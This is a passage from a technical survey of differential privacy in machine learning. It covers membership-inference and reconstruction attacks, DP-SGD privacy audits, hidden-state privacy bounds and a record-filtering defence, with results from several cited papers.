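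For the Gaussian mechanism, Lowy and colleagues report PMP values below 0.9 where ε was 10 for data from the parent set. The guarantee is weak because the result uses δ = 0.01 with 100 records, and δ should be less than 1/n. But the bound is cautious. It compares datasets that differ only in the target and its replacement, so it would hold even if the attacker knew the other 99 records. The true leakage could be much lower.

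Practical membership privacy (PMP) can hold even when differential privacy fails completely. In Lowy and colleagues' proof, the parent set contains the numbers 0 to 5, the dataset is a random three of them, and the mechanism publishes the remainder when their sum is divided by 6. Ten possible datasets contain 0 and ten don't. In each group, every remainder comes up once or twice, so seeing the remainder changes the odds that 0 is in the data by at most a factor of two. PMP therefore holds with ε = ln 2, and the attacker can be right at most two-thirds of the time.

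But the mechanism isn't differentially private for any finite ε, because it adds no noise and changing one record by 1 always changes the answer. If the published remainder is 1, an adversary who knows that two of the numbers are 2 and 5 can work out that the third is 0.

With six numbers in the dataset instead of three, a similar mechanism has a PMP ε below 0.08, but the worst-case adversary can still work out the last record exactly. Lowy and colleagues offer PMP as a way to interpret ε, not as a substitute for differential privacy, and note that it doesn't compose the way differential privacy does.

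### Attackers with limited reference data

The attacker in these definitions knows the population's distribution exactly or has a complete list of candidates. A real attacker has to estimate the distribution from *reference data*, meaning other records from the same population. If it estimates the average blood pressure change from m reference patients, the error in that estimate adds N²v/m to the variance of its prediction of the total for N unknown patients. In the earlier example, an attacker who knows none of the 10,000 other records has μ = 0.10 if it knows the average exactly, 0.07 if it estimates the average from 10,000 reference patients, and 0.01 if it estimates it from 100.

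*The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* (Haghifam, Smith and Ullman, 2025) studies how many reference records an attacker needs to infer membership when a hospital publishes the averages of d measurements over n patients. The hospital adds noise to each average, with a standard deviation ρ times that of a single patient's measurement. An attacker who knows the population exactly can succeed once d is at least on the order of n + n²ρ².

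An attacker that knows how the measurements vary and correlate, but not their averages, needs only on the order of the smaller of n and 1/ρ² reference records. An attacker that must also learn this variation and correlation needs on the order of n + n²ρ². For n = 10,000 and ρ = 0.1, ignoring constant factors, the first attacker needs about 100 records and the second about a million, which is 100 times as many as the hospital used. Having more measurements doesn't reduce the second requirement.

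The proof covers averages of normally distributed data, not neural networks, and it rules out attacks that work across many populations. It doesn't show that any particular mechanism is hard to attack with few records.

Experiments on neural networks also suggest that the attacker's reference data matter, though the experiments limit the attacker in different ways. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports that LiRA, which compares a model with reference models trained with and without the target record, needs tens or hundreds of reference models. A newer attack needs only one or two. Earlier work that attacked a small language model using a single reference model lost precision, because the attacker had less evidence of how a record normally scores when the model was not trained on it.

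*Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025) considers an attacker who has reference data for only some of the classes in the training data. Someone attacking a hospital's model, for example, might have public records of common diseases but none of a rare one. They would then have to infer whether a patient with the rare disease was in the training data by using reference models trained without any examples of it.

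*ImpMIA* (2025) finds that attacks based on imitation models break down when the attacker can't reproduce the original training conditions. Its own attack needs no imitations, only the model's parameters and a larger set of records that includes the training data. This set is much like Lowy and colleagues' parent set, except that the attacker doesn't know what fraction of it the trainer used. Under these conditions, the *ImpMIA* attack detects more members at low false positive rates than the earlier attacks.

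An attack may therefore fail as much because of its method as because the attacker lacks knowledge. Haghifam and colleagues point out that the usual attacks use reference records only to set the score above which they report membership. About as many records as the model trained on are enough for that, and more don't help. An attacker with far more data could use it to design a better score, so audits that rely on the usual attacks may underestimate the risk wherever records from the population are easy to get.

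## How much do access to the training run and control over it add?

The last two sections compared attackers by which records they know, but attackers also differ in how much of the training run they see and whether they can interfere with it. The standard proof for DP-SGD lets the adversary see the noisy result of every step and choose any gradient up to the clipping length C. Someone who downloads a hospital's finished model sees none of the steps, and could at most have added a record to the training data. Hiding the steps provably lowers ε for some simple models. For neural networks, most of the evidence that it helps comes from attacks that failed.

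### How an audit measures ε

An auditor picks a canary, trains many models with it and many without, and attacks each model to guess which kind it is. Differential privacy limits the attack's power to e^ε · α + δ, so

ε ≥ ln((1 − β − δ)/α).

The auditor substitutes the measured error rates and gets a lower bound on the true ε. Swapping α and β gives a second lower bound, and the auditor keeps the larger.

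Suppose an attack detects the canary in 17 of the 1,000 models trained with it and gives a false alarm for 2 of the 1,000 trained without it. The ratio of the two rates is 8.5, and ln 8.5 is about 2.1. But two false alarms could easily be due to chance. At 95% confidence, the false positive rate could be as high as 0.72% and the power as low as 0.99%, so the audit gives a lower bound on ε of only ln(0.99/0.72), or about 0.3. Nasr and colleagues measured these rates for CIFAR-10 models trained at ε = 4 and report a lower bound of 0.31.

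The number of training runs also limits how large an ε an audit can confirm. Even if the attack were right about all 2,000 models, the lower bound on ε would be only 5.6, so this method can't confirm an ε of 10 however much the models leak.

Later audits need fewer runs because they assume that the trade-off function has a Gaussian shape. The auditor calculates the effect size from the two error rates, as μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β), and converts it to ε. With 2,000 perfect guesses, this method can report an ε of about 36, which is higher than the data could support without the assumption. Auditors also often choose the attack's threshold using the same models on which they measure its success. Modi and colleagues warn that both shortcuts can inflate the measured ε, so it is not always a valid lower bound.

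### Six adversaries against the same algorithm

Nasr and colleagues audited DP-SGD with six increasingly powerful adversaries. They trained neural networks on MNIST (images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and Purchase shopping records, at ε = 1, 2, 4 and 10, and repeated most attacks 1,000 times.

| What the adversary sees | What it controls | Guaranteed ε | Measured ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from the final model | Nothing; the target is a random record | 4 (CIFAR-10) | 0.31 |
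| Final model | One malicious record | 2 (Purchase) | Slightly below 0.25 |
| Every step | One malicious record | 2 (Purchase) | 0.25 |
| Every step | A new malicious record at each step | 2 (Purchase) | 0.37 |
| Every step | The target's gradient | 1 | 0.3 |
| Every step | The target's gradient, all other records and the training settings | 4 | 3.6 |

Only the three Purchase rows are directly comparable, because the others use different data or a different ε.

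The first adversary checks how well the model predicts the target. It did barely better than chance on MNIST, perhaps because the digits are so similar that adding one to the training data hardly changes the model. To make a malicious record, the adversary trains imitation models and alters an input until they predict it badly, so that training on it will noticeably change the real model.

The fifth adversary puts the target's whole gradient on a few parameters that the other records barely affect, then looks for a change in them. The sixth also removes the interference from the other records. It labels each of them with whatever the initial model already predicts, which makes their gradients close to zero, and sets the learning rate to zero so that noise can't move the model away from that state. The privacy guarantee covers this setup, although it wouldn't train a useful model.

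Nasr and colleagues drew two conclusions. The first was that the accounting for DP-SGD is already tight against the worst-case adversary. Better analysis had lowered the ε of the same algorithm for years, but any further reduction would need a different algorithm or a weaker adversary.

Nasr and colleagues also found that attacks with realistic limits fall far short of the bound, mainly because the adversary can't insert gradients. Seeing every step instead of only the final model made little difference to an adversary with one malicious record. They therefore thought that a proof restricted to planted records might give a much lower ε, while one restricted to natural datasets would lower it only slightly.

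The second part of that prediction held up in 2023, when *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* reached the bound on ordinary datasets with an adversary who sees every update. Its method needs two training runs instead of thousands, because each step of a run is a separate chance to detect the canary. The auditor measures the leakage per step and combines the steps with the usual composition rules, so the result is an estimate for an adversary who sees the steps and can't show how much the final model leaks.

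### When hiding the steps provably helps

Noise from later steps can hide the effect of a record used earlier in training. Suppose the target's record is used only in the first step, where it shifts one parameter by C, and the other patients' gradients don't depend on the current state of the model. After T steps, the parameter contains noise with standard deviation zC√T, where z is the noise multiplier. The effect size μ is 1/z for someone who sees the first step and 1/(z√T) for someone who sees only the final model. With z = 1 and T = 100, μ falls from 1 to 0.1.

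If training uses the record at every step, the shifts add up to TC, and the effect size of the final model is √T/z. Composition gives the same effect size for an adversary who sees all T steps, so hiding the steps adds no privacy.

In real training, the other patients' gradients do depend on the current model, so a small early shift can affect every later step. The known proofs avoid this problem by assuming a *convex* loss, which has no separate valleys. If the loss is also *smooth* (its gradient doesn't change too abruptly) and the steps are small enough, a step on the same data never moves two models further apart. The shift caused by the target therefore can't grow, and each step adds more noise that hides it.

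Ye and Shokri (2022), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)*, proved a bound on the privacy loss for *strongly convex* losses, which curve upwards by at least some minimum amount everywhere. Each step that uses the target adds a fixed amount to the privacy loss, and each step that doesn't use it shrinks the total by a constant factor. The privacy loss therefore levels off, whereas under composition it grows with every pass through the data. In one of their examples, with 50 records in batches of 2, each new pass shrinks the privacy loss from earlier passes to about 59% of its previous value, so all the earlier passes together never count for more than about 2.4 times as much as one of them.

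A record in the last batch gets less protection because no later step adds noise. Ye and Shokri also note that their analysis matters most when a model needs many passes over the data to learn well. With only a few passes, composition adds little to the privacy loss anyway.

Altschuler and Talwar (2022), in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, dropped the requirement of strong convexity. They assume a smooth, convex loss and keep the parameters inside a region of diameter D, moving them back to its edge whenever a step takes them outside. If no gradient is longer than L, the learning rate is η and the dataset has n records, the privacy loss stops growing after roughly

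Dn/(Lη) steps.

One record changes the average step by at most ηL/n, so two runs on neighbouring datasets would need about nD/(ηL) steps to drift to opposite sides of a region of diameter D. Once they are that far apart, they can't become any easier to distinguish.

With 10,000 records, D = L = 1 and η = 0.1, ε stops growing after around 100,000 steps, or 1,000 passes with batches of 100. Until then it grows with the square root of the number of steps, so after 400,000 steps ε is about half what composition would give, up to a constant factor. Altschuler and Talwar also prove a matching lower bound, so until ε stops growing, hiding the steps can improve the worst-case ε by at most a constant factor.

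They consider the bounded region a mild condition and say that smoothing the loss can replace the assumption that it is smooth. Convexity appears to be essential. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so training can take two nearly identical models to different local minima.

### Why the proof doesn't extend to neural networks

*Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, by Cebere, Bellet and Papernot, constructs a loss on which later training preserves an early shift. The target's gradient enters only at the first step and moves a single parameter from about 0 to about C. Every later batch pushes the parameter as hard as clipping allows, in one direction if it is above C/2 and in the other if it is below, so the later gradients still depend on whether the target was included.

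How well this works depends on the batch size. A batch of B records can push the parameter by up to BC, while the noise has scale zC. If B is large enough relative to z, an adversary who sees only the final model reaches the full bound, so hiding the steps gives no protection. If B is small, the noise sometimes carries the parameter across the threshold, and the measured ε falls below the bound. It then settles at a positive value instead of falling towards zero as it does in the convex case.

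Annamalai independently reached the large-batch result in 2024 with a different construction. Cebere and colleagues point out that this construction assumes large batches, so it doesn't rule out a benefit for small batches. An earlier proof by Asoodeh and Diaz gives a privacy loss that may level off for non-convex losses, but it requires either bounded parameters or strong weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero. Cebere and colleagues consider these conditions unrealistic for large networks.

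The settling value matters if a hospital hopes to remove a patient's influence from a model by continuing to train without that patient's record. Enough further steps can make the record's influence negligible in convex models, but Cebere and colleagues conclude that this method can't guarantee complete deletion in neural networks.

A real dataset is unlikely to produce a loss this adversarial. The construction rules out a proof that hiding the steps helps for every non-convex loss and batch size, but it doesn't show that a particular network leaks this much.

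### Audits that see only the final model

Cebere and colleagues also audited ordinary networks on real data. Their adversary has to choose its gradients before training starts. It can put the full length C on the same randomly chosen parameter at every step, then compare that parameter's final value with its initial value.

On CIFAR-10, with 250 steps and batches of 128, this attack matched the theoretical bound. The other records barely interfere because their gradients are spread over so many parameters. In a model with 1.5 million parameters, a batch of 128 contributes about 0.0001C to each one on average. A network with only 68 parameters, trained on housing data in batches of 400, was harder to attack. Choosing a parameter at random no longer reached the bound, but the adversary came close by simulating the training beforehand and picking the parameter that moved least.

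The attack fell short of the theoretical bound when Cebere and colleagues inserted the gradient only at every 5th or 25th step and trained for proportionally longer. This didn't change the bound, because the adversary knew which steps used the canary. The signal also stayed the same, but the final model had 5 or 25 times as much noise variance. By the calculation above, this divides the adversary's effect size by about 2.2 or 5, as long as the other gradients don't respond to the canary. The known attacks on real data therefore leave a gap below the bound in this setting, and part of that gap may be real protection.

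Planted records were harder to detect than planted gradients in the audits by Pradhan and colleagues described earlier. An adversary who can plant only a record has less control, because the length and direction of the record's gradient depend on the model. *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, by Annamalai and De Cristofaro, still came fairly close to the bound by choosing the model's initial parameters. The proof for DP-SGD holds for any initial parameters, including those chosen by someone else, as when a hospital fine-tunes a downloaded model.

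Annamalai and De Cristofaro pre-trained the initial model on data similar to the private data. The model already predicted ordinary records well, so their gradients were small and the gradient of the canary, a blank image, stood out. On MNIST at ε = 10, five passes of pre-training reduced the average length of the clipped gradients at the first private step from 1.00 to 0.51. The table compares the measured ε for random and pre-trained initial parameters.

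| Guaranteed ε | MNIST, random | MNIST, pre-trained | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 1.89 | 0.20 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 3.41 | 6.48 | 0.69 | 4.96 |

Each estimate is an average over five audits of 200 models. The values near zero at ε = 1 and 2 are partly due to the small number of models. Without the Gaussian assumption, an audit of 200 models cannot give an estimate of ε above about 3.5, so the figures of 4.96 and 6.48 depend on that assumption.

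Models trained on smaller datasets leak more. With 1,000 training images and a guarantee of ε = 10, the measured ε was 7.21 on MNIST and 6.95 on CIFAR-10. Raising the clipping length C reduced leakage, because the noise grows with C while the canary's gradient does not.

The audit came closest to the bound when Annamalai and De Cristofaro retrained only the last layer of a large image model. They measured an ε of 9.33 against a bound of 10, although the paper's introduction gives 8.30. The measured ε was this high even though retraining one layer is a convex problem, for which the theory of Altschuler and Talwar might seem to promise stronger privacy. Every batch in these audits contained the whole dataset, so the canary added to the signal at every step and no step added only noise.

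Most trainers use smaller random batches. Annamalai and De Cristofaro leave open whether an adversary limited to planted records could approach the bound with such batches and a realistic loss and dataset.

### A filter that makes known attacks fail

Modi and colleagues proposed in August 2026 that designers should try to lower the measured ε as well as the proven one. They modified DP-SGD to remove suspicious records during training. After each pass through the data, the trainer scores every record, for example by the largest entry in its gradient, and permanently drops the few highest-scoring records in each class.

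Removing records in a way that depends on the data could easily break a privacy proof. Modi and colleagues avoid this by letting each score depend only on the record itself and the current model, which is already private. Suppose two neighbouring datasets have scores of {1, 2, 5} and {1, 2, 5, 9}, and the filter drops the highest. This leaves {1, 2} and {1, 2, 5}, which still differ in one record. The same holds for any number of dropped records, so each step of training still runs on neighbouring datasets and the usual accounting gives the same ε. The proof also requires that the order of the records doesn't matter. It would not cover a filter that compared each record with the average gradient, because one record can change the average and therefore every record's score.

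Each audit used planted records, access to the final model only, and 400 models. The table shows the measured ε for models with a guarantee of ε = 10.

| Planted record | Dataset | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image altered to mislead the model | MNIST | 3.03 | 0 |
| Image altered to mislead the model | CIFAR-10 | 1.14 | 0.07 |
| Ordinary image with a wrong label | MNIST | 2.45 | 0.69 |
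| Ordinary image with a wrong label | CIFAR-10 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Image along the direction in which the data vary least | MNIST | 3.46 | 0 |
| Image along the direction in which the data vary least | CIFAR-10 | 2.93 | 0 |

Test accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in all six cases. In a wider set of tests with blank or random canaries, it fell by more than 1.5 points only once, from 87.7% to 83.1% on shopping records at ε = 10. The measured ε rose slightly with the filter in three of those tests, probably by chance.

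The filter removed 8.3% of the MNIST training set and 10% of CIFAR-10. In hospital data, the records with the largest gradients would often belong to patients with unusual conditions, and the model would learn less about them. Modi and colleagues found that the effect on minority groups was mild if the group was large enough or the filter dropped few records.

They also optimised an image to escape their own filter, but the filter still dropped it, on average after at most 17 of the 100 passes. Even without the filter, the optimised image's presence in the training data was harder to detect, with a measured ε of 1.96 compared with 2.45 for the image they started from.

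Attacks that insert gradients did much better. In one, the adversary inserted 500 identical gradients just small enough to stay below the filter's threshold, and the measured ε was 27.26 with or without the filter. In another, it inserted 500 gradients of size 1 and 600 of size 5/6 in the opposite direction, so the two groups cancelled exactly. The measured ε was 4.43 without the filter. With the filter, the trainer dropped only the first group, so the second was no longer cancelled and the measured ε rose to 27.26.

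These figures measure the privacy of hundreds of records together, so they don't contradict a guarantee of 10 for one record. About 27 is also the highest value that can be measured with 400 models under the Gaussian assumption, so the true leakage for the group could be higher. Both attacks require detailed knowledge of the filter's settings. Modi and colleagues couldn't reproduce the cancelling attack with planted records because they couldn't control the size of the gradients throughout training.

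### Why a failed attack is not a guarantee

The filter leaves the proven ε at 10, and Modi and colleagues state that a low measured ε is not a formal guarantee. The measured value reflects only the attacks tried so far. On CIFAR-10, the ε measured by the same kind of audit rose from 0.69 to 4.96 when the adversary could choose the initial parameters, although the algorithm and its guarantee hadn't changed. Modi and colleagues audited only models that started from random parameters, so their results don't show how the filter would perform against that stronger attack.

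An earlier defence, HAMP, shows how quickly such results can become outdated. It protects a model by disguising how confident the model is in its answers. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr broke it with an attack that ignores confidence and only checks whether the model still labels slightly shifted or mirrored copies of an image correctly. When Modi and colleagues repeated this attack on HAMP, it detected 28.5% of the planted members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Against their own filter, tested without differential privacy, it detected 0.95%, which is still more than nine times the false positive rate.

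The results so far allow a comparison of how each limit on the adversary affects the proven ε and the measured one.

| Limit on the adversary | Proven ε | Measured ε |
|---|---|---|
| Sees only the final model; convex loss | Lower after enough steps | Still close to the bound if every batch contains the canary |
| Sees only the final model; neural network; target in every batch | Same | Same, if the adversary can insert gradients |
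| Sees only the final model; neural network; target in few batches | Same in general | Lower |
| Can plant a record but not a gradient | Same | Lower, but depends heavily on the initial parameters |
| Can't choose the other records | Same | Same, if the adversary sees every step and can insert gradients |
| Faces a filter that drops unusual records | Same | Close to zero for known planted records |

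For neural networks, only the third row offers much hope of proving a smaller ε by hiding the steps alone. When batches are small, many steps don't include the target, and some of its influence faded during those steps even on the loss that Cebere and colleagues designed to preserve it. But nobody has proved how much protection this gives on the losses of real networks, so for now a trainer can prove only the same ε for a hidden training run as for one that everyone can watch.

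## What changes when the adversary wants to reconstruct a record?

So far the adversary has had to choose between two possibilities, such as whether or not a record was in the training data, or whether a diagnosis was A or B. An adversary who wants to reconstruct a record has to choose among many more, and so needs more information from the model.

Suppose a note from a home visit contains the four-digit code for the box where a patient keeps a spare door key. If all codes are equally likely, an outsider has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing it. Under differential privacy with δ = 0, access to the model can multiply the outsider's odds of being right by at most e^ε. At ε = 1, that can raise a 50% chance of choosing correctly between two possibilities to at most 73%, and the chance of naming the code from 0.01% to at most 0.027%. Identifying the code takes about 13 bits of information, compared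 with one bit for choosing between two equally likely possibilities.

This extra protection depends on what the adversary doesn't already know. An adversary who has narrowed the code down to two possibilities only has to choose between them, as before, and common codes like 1234 are easier to guess even without the model. Bounds on reconstruction therefore start from the adversary's chance of success without the model.

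### An adversary who lacks one record

*Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) studies an *informed adversary*, which has the training algorithm, the finished model's parameters and every training record but one. It may also have side information about the missing record. Unlike the adversary in Kaissis and colleagues' game, it knows that this record was in the training data and wants to learn its contents.

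If a hospital trains a logistic regression to its optimum without noise, an adversary who knows the model and every record but one can recover the missing record exactly. At the optimum (ignoring regularisation), the gradients of all the records add up to zero, so the missing gradient is minus the sum of the others. That gradient is the patient's features multiplied by the model's error on the patient. The intercept is a feature that always equals 1, so its entry in the gradient is the error itself. If that entry is 0.2 and the entry for age is 10, the patient's age is 10/0.2 = 50.

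Neural networks have no such formula, so the adversary trains thousands of imitation models, each on the known records plus a different stand-in for the missing one. It then trains another network to predict the stand-in from an imitation model's parameters, and applies it to the real model's parameters. On MNIST digits, the reconstructions had an average squared error of 0.0089 per pixel, compared with 0.0232 for the most similar image the adversary already had. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the corresponding errors were 0.0049 and 0.0291.

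The attack failed when the adversary didn't know the model's initial parameters. A hospital that fine-tunes a public model gives this information away.

The reconstruction attack worked on one of the CIFAR-10 models even though a standard membership attack on that model did barely better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.51. The reconstruction attack knew all the other training records, so its success doesn't show that reconstruction is easier than membership inference. With the same knowledge, an adversary who can reconstruct a record accurately can also infer which of two candidates was in the training set, by checking which is closer to the reconstruction.

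### Reconstruction robustness

Balle and colleagues turn the task into a guarantee. Let π be a probability distribution that describes what the adversary believes about the target record, and let ℓ measure the error of a reconstruction. A mechanism M is *(η, γ)-reconstruction robust* if, for every set D₋ of other records and every attack R,

Pr[ℓ(Z, R(M(D₋ ∪ {Z}))) ≤ η] ≤ γ,

where Z is a random record from π. In words, no attack gets within η of the target with probability above γ.

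The baseline κ is the highest chance of success that any fixed guess has without the model. For the key box, κ is 1/10,000 if all codes are equally likely. Balle and colleagues prove that a mechanism with δ = 0 has γ = κe^ε. For Gaussian noise with effect size μ, their bound is

γ = exp(−(√ln(1/κ) − μ/√2)²),

as long as μ²/2 is below ln(1/κ). At μ = 1 it limits the chance of finding the code to 0.44%.

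They also prove a converse: a mechanism is differentially private if it sufficiently limits exact reconstruction for every possible pair of candidate records, with suitable prior odds. Reconstruction robustness is therefore a weaker guarantee than differential privacy only when the assumed adversary has more than two candidates to choose from.

When the adversary is uncertain enough about a record, even a large ε gives strong protection against reconstruction. Suppose a record is a list of 100 numbers, and the adversary knows only that its length as a vector is at most 1. If every such record is equally likely, the best guess made without seeing the model lands within 0.5 of the truth with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. For an adversary who sees a model trained with ε = 50, the probability of guessing that closely is still at most about four in a billion.

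*Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning* (2022) avoids choosing a prior by bounding the average error of an unbiased adversary, one whose reconstructions are correct on average. But it acknowledges that real attackers probably aren't unbiased, because they can use prior knowledge, such as the fact that neighbouring pixels in an image tend to be similar.

### A tighter bound for DP-SGD

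Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, tightened the bound by using the full trade-off function. Suppose the hospital trained the model without the target record. The adversary's guess would then be right with probability at most κ. A correct guess is therefore like a false alarm in a membership test with a false positive rate of κ. When the hospital does use the record, a correct guess can't be more likely than the power of the best such test. For Gaussian noise, this gives

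γ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + μ).

For the key box at μ = 1, the bound falls from 0.44% to 0.33%. With ten equally likely candidates, it falls from 52% to 39%. If DP-SGD uses random batches, the bound has no such simple formula, so Hayes and colleagues estimate it by simulation.

The bound was then tested with an attack in which the adversary sees the noisy gradient at every step and has a shortlist of candidate records, one of which is the target.

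1. At each step, it subtracts the gradients of the records it knows.
2. It calculates the gradient that each candidate would have produced, and takes the dot product with what is left.
3. It adds up each candidate's scores over all the steps and picks the highest.

Hayes and colleagues ran the attack, with ten candidates per target, on an image model whose last layer they had retrained on 500 CIFAR-10 images. The attack came very close to the bounds at ε = 1, 10 and 100, which are about 16%, 76% and nearly 100% by the formula above. At ε = 10, the model's accuracy was 89%, compared with 94% without privacy, so the model was still useful but gave little protection against an adversary with ten candidates.

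The attack depends on knowing the other records. When the adversary didn't subtract their gradients, the attack did somewhat worse with four other records and no better than chance with 128. The failure of this one attack doesn't prove that an adversary without this knowledge can't succeed.

The same ε can also give different protection against reconstruction. At ε = 4 and with ten candidate records, the upper limit on the adversary's chance of identifying the right one was about 20% when each record had a 1% chance of entering a batch, and about 35% when nearly every record was in every batch. The attack succeeded 15% and 32% of the time, respectively. A hospital that cares about reconstruction should therefore calculate the limit from its training settings, not from ε alone.

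### An adversary who knows only the population

Most outsiders don't have the other records. Cummings and colleagues define *distributional reconstruction robustness* for an adversary who knows only the distribution the records come from. The hospital draws n independent records from that distribution and runs the mechanism. The adversary sees the output and names one record.

Since the adversary has no particular target, Cummings and colleagues define success in two ways:

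- *Average*: the guess is within η of a record picked at random from the dataset.
- *Best case*: the guess is within η of any record in the dataset. This measures the risk to whoever is easiest to reconstruct.

They prove that if a mechanism has reconstruction robustness γ, the adversary's probability of success is at most γ under the average definition and nγ under the best-case one. With δ = 0, differential privacy therefore gives limits of κe^ε and nκe^ε. The factor n is unavoidable because the guess can match any of n records. If one value has probability 1/n, an adversary who guesses it without seeing any output matches at least one record about 63% of the time.

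The converse is false, because a mechanism can resist the average adversary without being reconstruction robust. Suppose a mechanism publishes one record if all the others consist entirely of zeros, and otherwise publishes nothing. If records are random strings of k bits, such a dataset almost never occurs, so the average adversary succeeds with probability about 2⁻ᵏ. But reconstruction robustness has to hold for every dataset, and on these datasets the informed adversary always succeeds.

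These theorems apply the informed adversary's bound to a weaker adversary without lowering it. Not knowing the other records probably makes the target harder to reconstruct, but the bound doesn't account for this. The best-case limit is also often too loose to be useful. For example, the Israeli birth release had about 166,000 records and ε = 9.98. Taking δ as 0, nκe^ε is below 1 only if the most common record has a probability below about 3 in 10 billion. The records have only six attributes, such as birth month and the baby's sex, so the most common combination is almost certainly more likely than that.

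### Many targets and unequal priors

Swanberg and colleagues give a bound for a *generic attack game* that covers membership inference, attribute inference and reconstruction, against one target or many.

1. Each of n people has a secret, which comes independently from that person's own distribution. The adversary knows these distributions.
2. The mechanism runs on all the secrets. It may also use other records, which the adversary knows and can even choose.
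3. The adversary sees the output and makes any number of guesses.
4. An evaluator counts the people whose secrets the adversary got right.

The adversary may try to guess a missing diagnosis, a whole record, or the coin toss that decides whether a record goes into the data. A guess can count as correct if it is close enough. The only restriction is that the adversary's total score must be a sum of separate yes-or-no results, one per person.

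Let p be the chance that a guess about a person would be right without the output. If δ = 0, then after seeing the output, the chance is at most

e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p).

This is the earlier limit on the worst-case adversary's belief, rearranged and applied to any guess. The table shows how it changes with p.

| Chance without the output (p) | Limit at ε = 1 | Limit at ε = 8 | Limit at ε = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
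| 1 in 2 | 73% | 99.97% | Over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10 | 23% | 99.7% | Over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.27% | 75% | Over 99.99% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0003% | 0.3% | 99.8% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0000003% | 0.0003% | 33% |

At ε = 8, the limit on the adversary's probability of reconstructing a record is about 0.9997 if the prior probability p of guessing it is 1/2, and about 0.003 if p is one in a million. The limit reaches 50% when ε is about ln(1/p), which is 14 for a one-in-a-million secret.

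With several targets, the chance of reaching any given number of correct guesses is at most what it would be if each guess succeeded independently with the probability above. For example, suppose an adversary guesses a secret with p = 1/1,000 for each of 100 patients. At ε = 2 the limit is 0.73% per patient, so the chance of getting five or more right is at most about 0.1%. If δ is above zero, the simplest version of the bound adds nδ to this probability.

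In this bound, p is the prior probability of the guess the adversary makes, whereas κ is the prior probability of the easiest guess. If 18% of people choose the same password, κe^ε is already above 1 at ε = 2, even for an adversary who extracts a password that only one person in a million chooses.

The bound requires the targets' secrets to be independent. Suppose identical twins are both in the data and always share a genetic diagnosis. Changing the diagnosis changes two records, so the relevant privacy parameter is 2ε. For a diagnosis with p = 1/1,000 and a guarantee of ε = 4, the limit rises from 5% to 75%. If the adversary already knows one twin's record, it knows the other's diagnosis before seeing the model, so p is 1.

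The bound also assumes replace-one adjacency, so a developer whose software reports ε under add/remove adjacency has to convert it first.

### Extracting secrets from a language model

Swanberg and colleagues applied the bound to three kinds of secret that a language model might memorise: random nine-digit numbers, nine-digit passwords, and names in the Enron emails, a public collection of company messages. Each random number has a prior probability of one in a billion. For passwords, they assumed a few are extremely popular, as "123456789" is in practice. For names, they used the language model GPT-2 to estimate how likely each candidate was, given the surrounding text.

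The adversary's success is measured by *advantage*, (posterior − prior)/(1 − prior), which is 0 for an adversary who learns nothing and 1 for one who becomes certain. At ε = 1, the limit on the advantage was 0.24 for the most common password and far below 0.05 for the median one. At ε = 10, the limit was negligible for random numbers but close to 1 for the most likely passwords and names.

The table gives the largest ε that keeps the advantage at 0.05 or below for the easiest secret of each kind, at δ = 10⁻⁵.

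| Secret | Largest ε |
|---|---|
| Random nine-digit number | 17.8 |
| Name in an email | 2.37 |
| Nine-digit password | 0.25 |

An audit that plants only random numbers could therefore make ε = 10 look safe for a model that exposes people with common passwords. The password figure depends heavily on the assumed distribution. An ε of 0.25 corresponds, by the formula above, to a prior of about 18% for the most common password.

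Swanberg and colleagues also attacked a real model, GPT-2, which they fine-tuned with DP-SGD on 100 planted secrets. Each secret was a label followed by one of ten newly created tokens. The adversary had the final model, the labels and the prior probabilities of the ten tokens, and chose the token that best fitted both the model and the prior. For comparison, they ran the best possible attack on a simplified mechanism that adds Gaussian noise directly to the secrets.

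The best attack on the simplified mechanism almost matched the bound when the tokens were equally likely, but fell short when the priors were unequal, so the bound is somewhat loose in that case. The attack on GPT-2 did about as well as the best attack at ε = 1 and ε = 100 but much worse at ε = 10. Swanberg and colleagues suggest that the GPT-2 attack did worse there because it saw only the final model, which may have forgotten secrets it memorised earlier in training. The experiment used only ten possible tokens, so it tests the bound but doesn't show how hard it is to extract a nine-digit number.

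Another experiment used noisy counts from a table of 100 people. At ε = 1, the adversary correctly inferred the sex of 65 people, compared with 56 from prior knowledge alone. The upper bound on correct inferences, at 95% confidence, was 84. When an attribute has only two common values, the bound permits much more accurate inference than prior knowledge alone, even at a small ε.

### Attacks that fail at very large ε

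Several experiments have found that DP-SGD prevents reconstruction even when ε is too large to give a meaningful limit on membership inference. When Balle and colleagues trained their digit classifier with DP-SGD, even a large ε defeated the attack with negligible loss of accuracy. At small ε, the attack produced realistic images of the wrong digits. *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging* (2023) reports that very large privacy budgets can prevent reconstruction with little loss of performance.

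The range of 10² to 10⁹ that Swanberg and colleagues quote also draws on experiments with text. In one, *The Secret Sharer* (2019) planted random numbers in a language model's training data and tried to extract them. The attacker knew the text before the number but had no other training data.

The ε at which an attack starts to work depends on what the adversary sees and already knows about the target.

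| What the adversary sees | What it knows about the target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final model | Thousands of similar images | Fails at any reasonable ε |
| Every step | The label, image size and range of pixel values | Starts to work at ε of 10² to 10³ on MNIST and 10³ to 10⁴ on CIFAR-10 |
| Every step | A shortlist of ten images | Right about three times in four at ε = 10 on CIFAR-10 |

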